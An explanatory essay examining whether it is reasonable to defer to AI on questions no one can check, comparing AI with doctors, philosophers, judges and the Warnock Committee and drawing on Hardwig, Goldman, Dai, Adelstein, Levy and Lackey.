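# Trusting AI on questions no one can check: the comparison with philosophers and other experts

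## What is the comparison with human experts supposed to show?

An uncheckable question is one whose answer no human can confirm by observation, proof or later results. Philosophy has many of them, such as what makes a life go well and which beings are conscious. People who think about the long-run effects of AI disagree about whether anyone should accept an AI's answers to such questions. Matthew Adelstein, who writes on ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, defended handing high-stakes decisions to AI in a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argued that this is the most likely route to a great future. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and his writing on AI safety, doubts that AI philosophy deserves trust while humans understand so little about how philosophy makes progress.

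The dispute is about deference, which means adopting a view because a source holds it, without being convinced by the reasons for it. Someone who checks each step of an AI's argument and is persuaded has not deferred. The distinction is less clear in practice. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) grants that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but still sees better reason to take a piece seriously when a respected colleague chose the words than when a language model generated them and the colleague merely agreed to them afterwards. Readers can seldom confirm every step of a philosophical argument, so they rely partly on their confidence in the writer.

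### The argument and the reply

The case against deferring to AI on uncheckable questions runs roughly as follows.

1. No human can confirm an AI's answer to an uncheckable question, so nobody would discover that a wrong answer was wrong.
2. It is reasonable to defer to a source on some kind of question only if one has good grounds for thinking the source reliable on that kind of question.
3. The best ground is a track record, meaning the source's past answers compared with what turned out to be true. By premise 1, no AI can have a track record on uncheckable questions.
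4. No other ground is strong enough to take its place.
5. So it is not reasonable to defer to an AI on uncheckable questions.

Defenders of AI often reply with an argument by analogy to human experts. Tsai and Ku, two philosophers in Taiwan, describe one case where this reply comes up. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman had argued that AI may undermine practical wisdom, the capacity to make good practical judgments. A critic can ask why people should not just defer to the AI, especially if it is superintelligent.

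1. Laypeople, who lack the training to judge the experts' reasoning in a field, constantly defer to experts whose work they cannot check.
2. They are reasonable to do so.
3. A capable enough AI would stand to all of humanity as an expert stands to a layperson, in every respect that makes the layperson's deference reasonable.
4. So it would be reasonable for humans to defer to such an AI on questions they cannot check.

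The reply's first two premises are enough to defeat the crude objection to AI that nobody should ever accept an answer they cannot check. That rule would also forbid patients from relying on their doctors. The numbered argument against AI is harder to answer because it does not rely on such a broad rule. When a layperson cannot check an expert's work, usually someone else can, or later events will show whether the expert was right. Neither kind of check is available for an uncheckable question. The reply therefore depends on its third premise, which the first two do not support.

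### Ross's defence of opaque AI

In *AI and the expert* (2022), the philosopher Amber Ross uses the comparison to defend opaque AI, meaning systems whose route from input to answer people cannot follow. Earlier writers had asked whether an AI should have to explain itself as well as an ordinary person explains an ordinary decision, but Ross thinks a specialist is a better comparison. A doctor could make a diagnosis fully transparent to a patient only by giving the patient something like the doctor's own training. Patients defer to doctors without that training, and Ross considers this both reasonable and ethical.

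Ross turns to the philosopher John Hardwig for the justification. In 1985 Hardwig imagined a layperson who has not done the relevant inquiry, is not competent to do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it. Hardwig thought this person could still have good reasons for adopting the expert's belief. These would be reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it.

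Ross adapts these conditions to machines. Opaque AI becomes a candidate for a task with serious consequences when neither humans nor transparent systems have done the task on that scale, no transparent system practically could, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. The benefits of success must also outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone. The argument rests on Ross's view that people want transparency mostly as a stand-in for trustworthiness, so other evidence of trustworthiness can serve the same purpose.

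With human experts, that evidence comes largely from institutions and from other experts. Licensing boards admit doctors and remove bad ones, and laypeople can see whether many independently trained specialists converge. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed such facts among the signs laypeople can use to judge an expert's reliability. Ross would like a similar certification process for AI, and several models with different architectures and training data, whose agreement would count in their favour.

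Ross acknowledges that AI lacks the long run of successes through which certifying bodies earned their standing. Ross tentatively suggests counting epochs, the passes a neural network makes through its training data, as a substitute for the passage of time. This looks weak, because an epoch fits a model more closely to the data it already has. If the data contain no confirmed answers to a question, more epochs will not supply any.

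Ross's examples also limit how far the argument applies. They include weather forecasting, medicine, climate science and food production, all fields in which people eventually find out, at least roughly, whether the experts were right. Ross ends by insisting that humans stay involved to make value judgments in particular cases and to weigh costs and benefits that have no common measure. Many uncheckable questions require judgments of this kind. A defender of AI philosophy can use Ross's account of why opacity alone doesn't rule out trust, but that account doesn't support deferring to AI about values.

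### Three ways of being unable to check

A surgical patient cannot judge whether the surgeon chose the right technique, and cannot watch the operation. Surgery can still be judged by whether patients recover. One recovery is weak evidence, since people sometimes get better after bad surgery, but the results of a thousand operations are much stronger. A hospital can count deaths and complications without understanding the surgeon's reasoning, and it could do the same for an AI that planned operations.

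Later events may never expose a mistake in a mathematical proof. Few people can follow a modern proof in number theory, but other mathematicians can check it line by line. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) treats mathematics as distinctive because a proof settles the debate, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Laypeople rely on the mathematicians who check the proof and have little need to trust whoever produced it, so it hardly matters whether that was a person or a machine.

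Suppose a company runs a program that holds conversations, and someone asks whether the program is conscious. The answer could determine whether switching it off is trivial or grave. Dai observes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that solving AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, which is notoriously hard to get. Asking the program is little help, because a system trained on human writing could talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Even a sincere report may mislead about welfare, since a being might want to stay alive even though its life is bad on balance. Dai thinks it quite possible that evolution left humans in this position.

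Specialists can partly check a theory of consciousness by showing that it contradicts itself or has absurd consequences. But they can't test the surviving theories against the facts about which things are conscious. If an AI wrongly declared that digital minds of a certain design feel nothing, no patient's death would reveal the error, as it might in surgery, and no referee would find a faulty step, as one might in a mathematical proof.

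### Why Dai doubts AI philosophy

Dai had this doubt well before the current models existed. When Forethought interviewed Dai in June 2026, they still discussed whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy is the study of what people are doing when they do philosophy, and why it works when it does.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to a variant of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Unlike an ordinary Turing machine, which halts once it has given its answer, this variant can go back and edit its answer and need never halt. It counts as having solved a problem if the edits eventually stop and the remaining answer is correct. Someone watching can't tell whether an answer that has not changed for a while is final. Philosophers likewise keep changing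 their minds as new arguments arrive, and never quite know when they are done.

Engineers might try to train an AI to imitate philosophical reasoning without first understanding it themselves. Dai divides this reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state of mind that affects how one does the other two. Machine learning might capture how people evaluate arguments, but there is little data on how they come up with them, and the hidden state can't be observed. An imitation could therefore agree with human philosophers on every question so far and disagree with them on the next. One reader of Dai's post proposed building better and better models of philosophy and testing them against new human reasoning and against each other. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would think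 to test because nobody has noticed them yet.

Dai allows some chance that imitation would turn out well and claims only that no one can be confident it would, so this is not a prediction that AI will be bad at philosophy.

Dai's later essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) makes the same point by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators at the time were notorious for drawing hands with four or six fingers. Anyone could spot the mistake, so developers got quick feedback, and they could photograph more hands if they needed more examples. With philosophy, people have neither quick feedback nor an easy supply of good examples. In the discussion below the essay, Dai added that almost nobody then trusted AI to do philosophy, because it was plainly bad at it. Dai worried that if AI came to seem much better at philosophy without really being so, many more people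 would trust it, and it could be hard to talk them out of it.

### Adelstein's analogy with human knowledge

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, first points out that humans know many things they cannot verify. We know that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago, looking old. Adelstein's less obvious examples include the falsity of logical positivism, a doctrine serious philosophers once believed, which holds that a statement has meaning only if experience can test it or if it is true by definition.

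Evolution selected for reproduction, and the ability to do philosophy came along as a by-product of general intelligence. AI developers can aim at philosophical competence much more directly, so Adelstein expects AIs to eventually match humans at philosophy and then surpass them. But Adelstein puts the odds that AIs could in principle get important moral questions right at about 60%, and concedes that the analogy between humans and AIs does not settle the matter.

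One objection is that humans have insight into ethics only because ethics is about humans. Perhaps moral truths are truths about what people would value under ideal conditions. Adelstein replies that this cannot explain knowledge of the nature of time or of whether God exists, since those answers don't depend on anyone's attitudes. And if moral truths depend on human attitudes, an AI should find them easier to discover, because it could investigate what people would value.

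The analogy succeeds against the view that an unverifiable answer can never be knowledge, but it does less to justify deferring to an AI. People can judge for themselves that the universe is older than five minutes, so they don't need to defer to an expert about it. Contested questions are harder. Adelstein claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what probability a person should give to a coin toss after waking from an experiment that erases memories, and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example. But a philosopher with the opposite answer may also claim to know it, and a bystander cannot tell which of them does. In Hardwig's terms, an AI might well have good reasons for its views, but a human would still need reasons to think so.

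Adelstein holds that people can recognise philosophy better than any they could write, as when many readers see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work. Dai, however, thinks it is hard to tell how well anyone is doing at philosophy. Both could be partly right if readers are recognising skill, such as careful distinctions or fair treatment of objections. Adelstein admits that the ideal follower of Kant and the ideal utilitarian might turn out to be equally good philosophers. In that case, a reader could identify the best philosophers and still not learn which moral theory is true. Adelstein rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, which is good enough for Dai's worry about merely apparent progress to apply.

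### The dilemma

Whoever relies on the comparison has to say which human experts the AI resembles, and both of the obvious choices are costly.

If the AI is like a doctor, the premise that people reasonably defer is secure, but doctors get feedback on their answers, which isn't available for questions no one can check. By Ross's own account, the bodies that certify experts have proved trustworthy only through repeated success over time. Where nobody can tell success from failure, it is unclear what certification would show.

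If the AI is compared to a philosopher, the questions are of the same kind, but people may not defer to philosophers. It is far from obvious that people who learn what most ethicists think about eating meat adopt that view because ethicists hold it. Dai thinks an individual working alone has little chance of reaching justified high confidence on many philosophical problems, even over a lifetime, which gives people little reason to defer. If that is correct, an AI could equal the best human philosophers and still not have earned anyone's deference.

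A defender might answer the dilemma by arguing either that people are wrong not to defer to philosophers or that an AI's reliability on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Either claim would need separate evidence, which patients' trust in surgeons does not provide.

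## How can a layperson reasonably trust an expert they cannot check?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how a layperson could tell a true doctor from a pretender. He and Critias are considering whether wisdom might be a "knowledge of knowledge", a general ability to recognise who knows something and who does not. Socrates doubts that this ability would help with doctors. To test a doctor, one must judge whether what the doctor says and does about health and disease is right. A layperson who is wise in other ways still could not do this, because it takes the medical knowledge that only another doctor has.

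Socrates' argument implies that the people who most need experts are the least able to find them. It assumes that a layperson can test a doctor only by testing the doctor's medical judgments. But a layperson might instead look at whether the doctor's patients recover, or at what other doctors think. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how much this kind of indirect evidence is worth.

### Trust that is partly blind

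In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) is nearly as pessimistic as Socrates about testing experts, but does not think this makes trusting them irrational. A patient who asks the right questions might expose a few obvious quacks. But to confirm a suspicion that an ordinary doctor is incompetent, the patient would generally have to know what doctors know. Asking other doctors helps to rank them, but then the patient is relying on more doctors. The patient's belief can still be rational because the patient can have good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons, which is the argument Ross borrows for AI.

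Hardwig argues for this mainly by pointing out how strange the alternative would be. If people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for themselves, the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would be, since each could master a smaller share of it. Specialists would have the same problem. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper in which 99 authors reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places analysed it. Many of the authors could not have explained where a particular number in the paper came from, so if they knew that the result was correct, they knew it largely by trusting their colleagues.

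Two conditions in this account matter for uncheckable questions. First, a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth just by finding out what others believe. Second, Hardwig's experts are people who have carried out sustained inquiry, which makes their views more likely to be right only if such inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. Cancer research meets both conditions. Someone who takes a cancer researcher's word that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not work is relying on studies that somebody did. Dai's doubts about AI philosophy are partly about whether anyone understands how, or how well, philosophical inquiry leads to the truth.

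Hardwig offers little help to a layperson whose experts disagree. He says the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose on an admittedly non-rational basis.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called trust in experts "at least partially blind", and then simply blind. Goldman took "blind" to imply that such trust has no rational justification, and set out to show that a layperson can have good reason to believe one supposed expert over another.

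Learning more about a speaker can change how much people should believe the speaker. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe the descriptions. You lose that reason if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can ask whether each eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts and lists five sources of evidence.

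Suppose a patient has a leaking heart valve. One surgeon, Ames, wants to repair it, and another, Boyd, wants to replace it with an artificial one. The patient knows nothing about heart valves.

The patient could begin by assessing the surgeons' arguments. Someone who can see that Ames's premises are true and support Ames's conclusion has a direct reason to believe it and does not need to defer. But much of a surgeon's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, claims within the field whose truth a layperson cannot judge. For example, the patient cannot tell whether damaged valve tissue will hold a stitch.

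The patient can still watch how the surgeons argue. Perhaps Ames answers every objection Boyd raises, while Boyd cannot answer several of Ames's. The patient cannot tell whether Ames's answers are correct, but may infer that Ames knows more about valves and that Ames's recommendation is therefore more likely to be right. The patient's conclusion about the valve thus rests on a judgment about the surgeons. Goldman thinks this reasoning is reasonable but delicate, since a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than a real expert.

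If most other surgeons side with Ames, that also counts in Ames's favour, provided they did not just copy one another. The patient can also look at how the institutions that train and license surgeons have rated the two. Goldman regards a credential as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Ames and Boyd are both licensed, so their licences don't help the patient choose between them, but specialist training in valve repair might. And if Boyd receives fees from a company that makes artificial valves, while Ames has no such interest, the patient has a reason to prefer Ames's advice.

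Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all, but to score past answers, a layperson would need to know which ones were correct, and they lack that knowledge. Goldman's solution is that a layperson who cannot check a claim at one time may be able to check it later. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On the day itself, anyone on the street in Santa Fe will know. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, other people can conclude that the predictor has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea how it works.

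Similarly, most people could not say what would fix a broken air conditioner, but they can tell whether it runs after the engineer has finished. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, especially when there are many possible answers. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. Someone who guesses which one of a hundred medicines is effective has one chance in ten thousand of being right twice in a row. So the patient could ask how many of Ames's and Boyd's patients were alive and well five years after their operations.

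Few experts have a record that a layperson can look up. Goldman argues that the ones who do can vouch for others. When surgeons with proven results train or assess other surgeons, their approval gives laypeople some reason to trust those surgeons. Much of the other evidence, such as a licence or a consensus, is therefore stronger when it comes from people with good track records.

Goldman does not claim to have solved the whole problem. For example, a juror who hears two expert witnesses cannot research their records.

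### Practical tests for citizens

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed similar tests for citizens, who have to vote on policies that depend on science they cannot assess. She argued that they can at least assess the scientists. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) describes her "hierarchy of expertise" as starting with people who have an undergraduate degree, then rising through holders of master's degrees and doctorates to active researchers, and then to winners of major grants and awards. The higher someone ranks, the more weight their word deserves. Anderson thought citizens could find the necessary information with a simple web search.

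Anderson also listed warning signs, which Grundmann takes up in *Experts*. They include using fraudulent methods, misrepresenting other people's arguments, selecting only the favourable evidence, and avoiding peer review, in which other specialists assess work before a journal publishes it. A layperson can sometimes notice these signs without knowing the field. Grundmann points out that their absence proves little, because plenty of honest and impartial people are not experts.

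Degrees and prizes are marks of status. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes a dilemma about how to define an expert. If an expert is anyone society treats as an authority, experts are easy to identify, but some of them are biased or badly informed and do not deserve deference. If an expert is someone who is in fact reliable, experts deserve deference, but laypeople will struggle to identify them. Anderson's hierarchy is therefore useful only to the extent that status correlates with reliability.

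### Do the tests create trust or extend it?

Levy agrees that these tests describe real marks of a reliable expert, and that people already use them. But he argues that applying them well would itself take expertise in the cases where laypeople most need help, when two apparent experts have a long-running dispute.

Climate change is one of Levy's main examples. People who deny that humans are warming the planet can learn to answer objections smoothly, and a practised debater may outshine a scientist who has never had to argue in public. The deniers often grant that most climate scientists disagree with them, but they attribute this to groupthink. To evaluate that charge, a layperson would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. All scientists rely on their colleagues to some extent, as when a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, but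 the right amount varies by field, and only an insider can know what it is. Credentials do not settle the matter either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the deniers. Each side also accuses the other of having financial motives.

Track records can also mislead. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Likewise, a patient who recovers after an operation may not have needed it.

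Levy concludes that people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the scientists who work there, while someone who trusts different institutions can check credentials just as carefully and end up believing the deniers. The tests therefore help people who already trusted the right institutions, and do little for anyone else. Levy compares a layperson who tries to get more out of the tests to an expert who judges questions in somebody else's field, a mistake philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

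This objection is less of a threat to the patient choosing between Ames and Boyd. Levy himself remarks that disputes tend not to persist when the record is easy to read, so he is mostly discussing cases in which the tests have already failed. He is right that the patient still has to trust the hospital to count deaths honestly and to allow for some surgeons taking on sicker patients. But relatives, journalists and courts don't need medical training to know that someone died in surgery, so people outside medicine could find out if the hospital falsified its figures. Patients' trust in surgeons depends on many institutions, but outsiders can check it against the facts at several points.

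Grundmann proposes that laypeople start from science as an institution, because agreement among experts doesn't help someone who does not yet know who the experts are. When science works properly, it selects its members for training or talent, makes them compete openly, and rewards rigour and critical thinking. Laypeople can therefore presume that working scientists are at least minimally competent, and then follow the consensus among them. They should drop the presumption if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko. Levy could reply that people who distrust science believe it has broken down already. Even so, Grundmann's proposal lets them argue about whether the field really excludes dissenters or tolerates fraud, which is a more definite question than whether a particular scientist is right.

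### Two philosophers of consciousness

Later in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates imagine a city in which nobody mistakes a pretender for an expert. Its people are healthier and safer at sea, and they have better coats and shoes. Yet Socrates is not sure they would be happy. To be happy, they would need to know good from evil, which neither doctors nor shoemakers can teach them. An expert on good and evil would be more valuable than any of the others, but also harder to recognise.

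Recognising an expert on consciousness is hard for similar reasons. In the earlier example of the company whose conversational program might be conscious, the managers have never studied the subject. They consult two philosophers before switching the program off for good. Carr holds that only a living body can be conscious, so the program is not. Dunn holds that the right pattern of information processing is enough, and that the program has it.

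The managers have an advantage over the heart patient, because they can probably follow much of what Carr and Dunn say. If one of the arguments convinces them, they have a reason to accept its conclusion without deferring to anyone. If neither does, they can still notice that Dunn handles objections better and infer that Dunn is the better philosopher. But to defer to Dunn, they would also have to infer that the better philosopher is more likely to be right, as the patient did with the more expert surgeon. That inference is doubtful for consciousness, because able philosophers have long defended both kinds of view, so skill in argument does not seem to lead people reliably to either.

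The managers cannot just go with the majority either. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes philosophy, among other fields, as rife with disagreement between people who are equally likely to be right. Hardwig's advice in such cases was to suspend belief. Worsnip discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer that an outsider has even less chance of working out an answer that the specialists as a group have failed to find. If philosophers did come to agree on a view about the program, their agreement would be good evidence only if they were more likely to agree on that view when it was true than when it was false.

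Carr and Dunn may have doctorates from the same department, although one of them must be wrong about the program. Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions helps explain how this can happen. Primary questions are the ones a field's researchers most want to answer. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments, and about what leading researchers make of them. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. A doctorate in philosophy is good evidence of this weak expertise, since examiners can tell whether a candidate understands the theories of consciousness and the objections to them. The examiners can't check whether the candidate favors the true theory, because no one has established which one it is.

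Evidence about interests is more useful. If Carr owns shares in the company, the managers have a reason to discount Carr's convenient conclusion. Anderson's warning signs are also useful, because a philosopher who misrepresents rival theories deserves less trust. But this evidence can only lower the managers' confidence in a philosopher, because even an unbiased and scrupulous one can easily be wrong about consciousness.

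Dunn has no track record on this question, because nothing like the day of the eclipse will show whether Dunn is right about the program. Grundmann argues more generally that philosophy is not a predictive science, so laypeople have no successful predictions to count. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, says that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent and uncontroversial way to check who is right, and that there is none for moral expertise. Dunn might have a good record on a related question that people can check, such as what brain scans will show when patients are under anaesthetic, but the managers would then need some reason to think that this success carries over to machines.

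Ross acknowledges that certifying bodies earn their standing through repeated successes. Because philosophy has no track record, its examiners, referees and prizes lack those successes too. This makes Levy's objection much harder to answer for philosophers than for surgeons. Managers who believe Dunn because a famous university employs Dunn are extending their trust in the university to Dunn, but they cannot find out whether the university is good at choosing people who are right about consciousness.

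### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks disagreement looks so damaging to expertise only because philosophers usually picture experts as authorities. On this view, which Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, people should let an authority's word replace their other reasons rather than weigh it against them. Drivers treat the law this way when they stop at a red light without considering how much of a hurry they are in.

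Raz defends this view on grounds of accuracy. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do. If I weigh its opinion against mine, I will sometimes prefer mine, and in those cases I will make mistakes at my own higher rate. Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time, and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to choose green on only about 75% of trials. If they spread those choices at random, they will be right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

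Lackey replies that always following an authority is less accurate than following it except when one knows it is wrong. To know this, people have to keep using their other reasons. She imagines a churchgoer who regards a pastor as an authority on morality and hears from the pastor that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer ought to reject the claim because of everything else they know about men and women, but they can't do so if the pastor's word has replaced all of those reasons.

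Lackey argues that people should treat every expert as an adviser, someone who can explain their reasoning and whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way. Many hospitals employ ethics consultants, who mostly help doctors and families think through their options and rarely tell them what to do. A layperson who cannot tell which of two advisers is right may still be able to tell which explains the issues clearly and takes other people's concerns seriously.

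Some laypeople know too little to evaluate an expert's advice at all. Lackey gives the example of someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue. She argues that this person may still have good evidence that the scientist is reliable, and can treat the scientist's word as nearly decisive. This works for forensic science because people can test its methods on samples whose origin they know. The company's managers have little evidence that either Carr or Dunn is reliable about consciousness, so Lackey's argument does not help them.

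The adviser model may suit philosophy better than science. Worsnip finds Lackey's objections more convincing when they concern a single expert than a broad consensus, since a well-established scientific result can sound absurd to outsiders. Worsnip thinks untrained people who draw their own conclusions from climate data are making a mistake, even if they happen to reach the right answer. In the dispute over the program, there is no consensus for the managers to override, and they can follow much of the argument.

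However, the qualities that make someone a good adviser are not signs that the person's views are true. Grundmann points out that people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. Carr and Dunn could both be excellent advisers, and so could an AI, if its skill at persuasion did not interfere. The managers might understand the dispute much better and discover mistakes in their own thinking, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether to switch off the program.

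## On which uncheckable questions does society already defer?

Societies often defer to judges and committees on questions no one can check. Judges rule on whether dying patients may have help to end their lives, and committees advise on when a human embryo begins to matter morally. No later event will show whether they were right. If people reasonably accept such decisions, defenders of AI can cite that as a closer precedent than trust in surgeons, whose results anyone can count.

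But only some people who accept a ruling come to believe what the judge or committee concluded, which is deference in the sense used so far. Others go along with the decision while still thinking it wrong. They grant the judge or committee only decision authority, which is the accepted right to settle what will be done even if others disagree.

### Supreme courts

In January 1994, four doctors, three dying patients and a nonprofit organisation sued to overturn Washington State's ban on assisting a suicide. They won in the trial court, lost before a panel of appeal judges, and won again when a larger group of judges from the appeals court reheard the case. The three patients had died by the time the US Supreme Court decided *Washington et al. v. Glucksberg et al* (1997), in which all nine justices voted to uphold the ban.

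The doctors had to obey, but they did not have to conclude that helping a dying patient to die is wrong, because the Court had not ruled on that. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a majority of five, asked whether American law had traditionally protected a right to such help. He found that English and American law had opposed it for over 700 years, which historians can check, and held that the Constitution does not protect it. He said he kept to history because recognising a new right largely removes the matter from public debate, and the justices may end up imposing their own policy preferences. The ruling, he wrote, allowed Americans to go on debating the morality of assisted suicide. The debate continued, and in 2008 Washington's voters made assisted suicide legal for terminally ill patients.

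The Court has sometimes gone further and settled a moral dispute for the whole country, as when it recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Opponents of abortion lived under that ruling for 49 years, many of them still convinced it was a grave mistake, until a differently composed Court overruled it in 2022. As Justice Robert Jackson had written in 1953, the justices were infallible only because their decisions were final.

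Several things limit this authority. The justices can rule only on cases that somebody brings. They publish their reasons, including their dissents. In the assisted suicide case, five justices wrote separately though they agreed on the result. Congress can remove a justice for misconduct, Congress and the states can amend the Constitution, and later justices can overrule earlier ones.

### Six philosophers advise the Court

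The same case gave the justices a chance to defer to philosophers. In *The Philosopher's Brief*, Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues (1996) urged them to recognise a right to assisted suicide for competent, terminally ill patients. The other signatories were Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson. All six were leading moral and political philosophers who disagreed about a great deal. Nozick, for instance, had written a famous attack on Rawls's theory of justice. Goldman would count their agreement as some evidence, since they clearly did not just adopt one another's views. Ronald Dworkin, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Death Debate*, knew of no earlier Supreme Court case in which a group had intervened "solely as general moral philosophers".

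The six argued that people have very different convictions about what gives a life value, and so about what kind of death suits the life they have led. They said a government that forbids all assisted suicide imposes one of those convictions on everybody. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), an abortion case the Court has since overruled, the justices had said that the Constitution protects the most intimate and personal choices people make. The six thought these must include choices about how to die.

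American patients could already have their life support switched off, but many people think that a doctor who does this merely lets nature take its course, whereas a doctor who prescribes lethal pills helps to kill. In response, the six asked the justices to imagine a doctor who lets an injured patient bleed to death in order to use the patient's organs. This doctor also lets nature take its course, they argued, but acts as wrongly as one who kills for organs. They thought both doctors do wrong because the patient wants to live, and that when a patient wants to die, it should not matter whether the doctor turns off a respirator or supplies pills. The six accepted that relatives or doctors might put pressure on patients, but thought that regulation could deal with this. Nevada's highest court, for example, already required two independent doctors to examine any competent patient who wanted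 to stop treatment.

Rehnquist was not persuaded. He wrote that the right to refuse treatment came from an old legal rule that forcing medicine on someone is battery, and that the Court had not simply deduced it from "abstract concepts of personal autonomy". He added that people widely and reasonably distinguish refusing treatment from assisted suicide. He responded to the arguments themselves, and the eminence of the ban's opponents played no visible part in his reasoning.

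This was not a complete defeat for the six. In The New York Review of Books in September 1997, Dworkin argued that five of the justices had left open the possibility of recognising such a right in a later case, though a letter to the magazine disputed this reading. The case is also an imperfect test of deference, because the justices had to interpret a constitution, and the philosophers had no special authority on how to do that. And the six asked the justices to let each patient judge when it is right to die, rather than to accept a particular view on that question.

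Still, it is hard to see how the justices could have deferred to ethicists even if they had wanted to, because they would first have had to decide which experts to follow. One group of bioethics professors urged them to uphold the ban and another urged them to strike it down. Religious organisations also filed on both sides. The American Medical Association supported the ban, while an association of medical students opposed it.

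### The Warnock Committee

In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research. The first baby conceived outside the body had been born four years earlier, and no British law restricted what scientists could do with human embryos. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) reports that nearly 300 organisations and individuals in the field gave evidence, and members of the public sent 695 letters and other submissions.

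*Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985) describes how her committee approached embryo research. Many people wanted to start by asking when life begins. Warnock thought the answer would settle nothing, because eggs and sperm are alive too. Others asked whether an embryo is a person. Warnock took this to be a question about how people ought to treat embryos, though it sounds like a question of fact. The committee therefore asked how people ought to treat them, and weighed destroying embryos against the medical benefits of research. In 1984 most members recommended allowing research under licence for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. They judged that destroying an embryo before then was not morally significant, a judgment Warnock called intuitive and perhaps sentimental. A minority thought that even the earliest embryo deserved the law's protection, because it could become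 a person.

The exact limit was partly a matter of convenience. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock report and the 14 day rule* summarises a talk many years later in which Warnock explained that she had proposed a number of days because a successful law has to be clear. She denied that the number was arbitrary. At about fourteen days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins after that. Before the streak appears, there is no trace of a nervous system.

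Members of Parliament did not defer to the committee. In 1985 they voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop embryo research, although it never became law. When the UK Parliament returned to the subject in April 1990, the government took no collective position. It had originally drafted its bill with alternative clauses, one allowing research and one not. The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that they must each make an ethical judgment, and described his own as a layman's. When one MP asked for the chief medical officer's professional opinion, Clarke was willing to pass on scientific and medical advice, but said that the officer had no policy of his own on the matter. MPs then rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195, according to a campaign group's count in The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*.

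Hammond-Browning attributes the reversal largely to scientists, who presented a united case and won over more and more politicians and voters while religious opposition fragmented. On this account, MPs changed their minds because other people persuaded them over several years. If they had been deferring to the committee, they would have had the same reason to support research in 1985.

The philosopher Peter Singer and the politician Deane Wells had suggested that ethical experts should staff such committees. Warnock replied that the only reason to call people ethical experts would be to have others accept their conclusions without question, and that nobody would accept them that way on matters of birth, death and the family. "We did not dictate, we advised," she wrote of her own committee, which is how Lackey thinks experts should behave. Warnock hoped for rules to which everyone could consent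 "whatever their mental reservations", and she largely succeeded, since scientists who find fourteen days too short obey the same law as people who think all such research is wrong.

The committee's authority was narrow. Ministers set its remit, which excluded abortion, and it could not make law. Parliament can change the law that resulted from its work. The HFEA, which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research in the UK, has recommended a longer limit, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has called for extensive public deliberation on reforming the law.

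### Religious authorities

Religion offers much clearer examples of deference in belief. Many Catholics believe that God is three persons in one because the Church teaches it, and few of them could reconstruct the theological arguments. Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021) remark in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* that most people take their religious views from their families. Warnock noticed that the people who felt certain about the moral issues before her committee were often committed to a religion that dictated, or seemed to dictate, moral attitudes.

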